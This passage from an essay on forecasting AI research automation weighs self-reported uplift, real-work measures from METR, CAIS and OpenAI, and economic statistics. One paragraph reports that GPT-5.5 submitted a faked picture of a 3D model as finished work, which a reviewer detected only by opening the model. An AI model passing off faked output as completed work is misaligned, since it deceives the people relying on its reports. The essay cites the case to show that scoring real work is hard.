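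Neither trend accounts for AI further speeding up its own development, and such a speedup would make the forecast dates earlier. Correcting for errors in self-reported uplift would probably make them later. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4 or 1.5. If staff who report working twice as fast with AI make the same mistake, they are really working about 1.4 times as fast, a gain of 40% instead of 100%. If that gain doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimated in August, the correction delays the forecast by about seven months. The delay would be longer if people's overestimates have grown along with AI's abilities.

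In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk, because of its framing, small sample and coarse answer options, and because people answer such questions inaccurately.

The agreement among forecasts for 2027 is also weaker than it looks, because most of them depend on information from one company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of the year, but Todd also used Anthropic's automation data. The later dates above are based on information from OpenAI.

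### Do these measures escape the faults of benchmarks?

Measures of real work avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. Researchers bring new tasks every day, so an agent can't have memorised the answers, and there is no fixed set of questions for the best models to exhaust. Training a model on a company's own research tasks also doesn't distort the measure if the milestone being forecast is the automation of that company's research.

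Real work is harder to score accurately. The Remote Labor Index uses human reviewers because CAIS found that AI reviewers, calibrated on older models, overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. One reason is that checking the work takes the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the model.

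OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to judge success, but only on tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Its errors may be much smaller than those CAIS found, but even a small error would distort the trend if it affected only the newest agents. If the classifier had overrated October's agents by a fifth and March's not at all, the true 50% horizon would have reached only 76 minutes, doubling every 12 months instead of every five.

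The definition of success can also change. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon's work may still save a researcher most of that afternoon, so the stricter November figures understate uplift even if they are accurate for full automation.

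The companies also choose what to measure and publish, and they have a stake in the results. Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR's assessment came out, and OpenAI used its September report to announce that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem, but only if they are free to publish what they find.

All of these series are also very short. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, but the Remote Labor Index started in October 2025 and the OpenAI comparison covers seven months. For now they are more useful for checking how far benchmark results overstate AI's ability at work than for replacing the benchmark trend. Two or three more years of data would change that, if the companies kept their methods the same.

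### Economic statistics

Productivity statistics are of little use to forecasters so far, although they cover the whole economy and don't depend on what AI companies report about themselves. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Some delay is expected, because businesses need time to adopt AI and reorganise work around it, and national figures average over every firm, including those that hardly use it. If AI made 5 percent of all work 30 percent faster, the economy would need only about 1.2 percent fewer hours for the same output, which is hard to tell apart from normal yearly variation. AI could therefore automate most research at a few companies before the effect was visible in national statistics.
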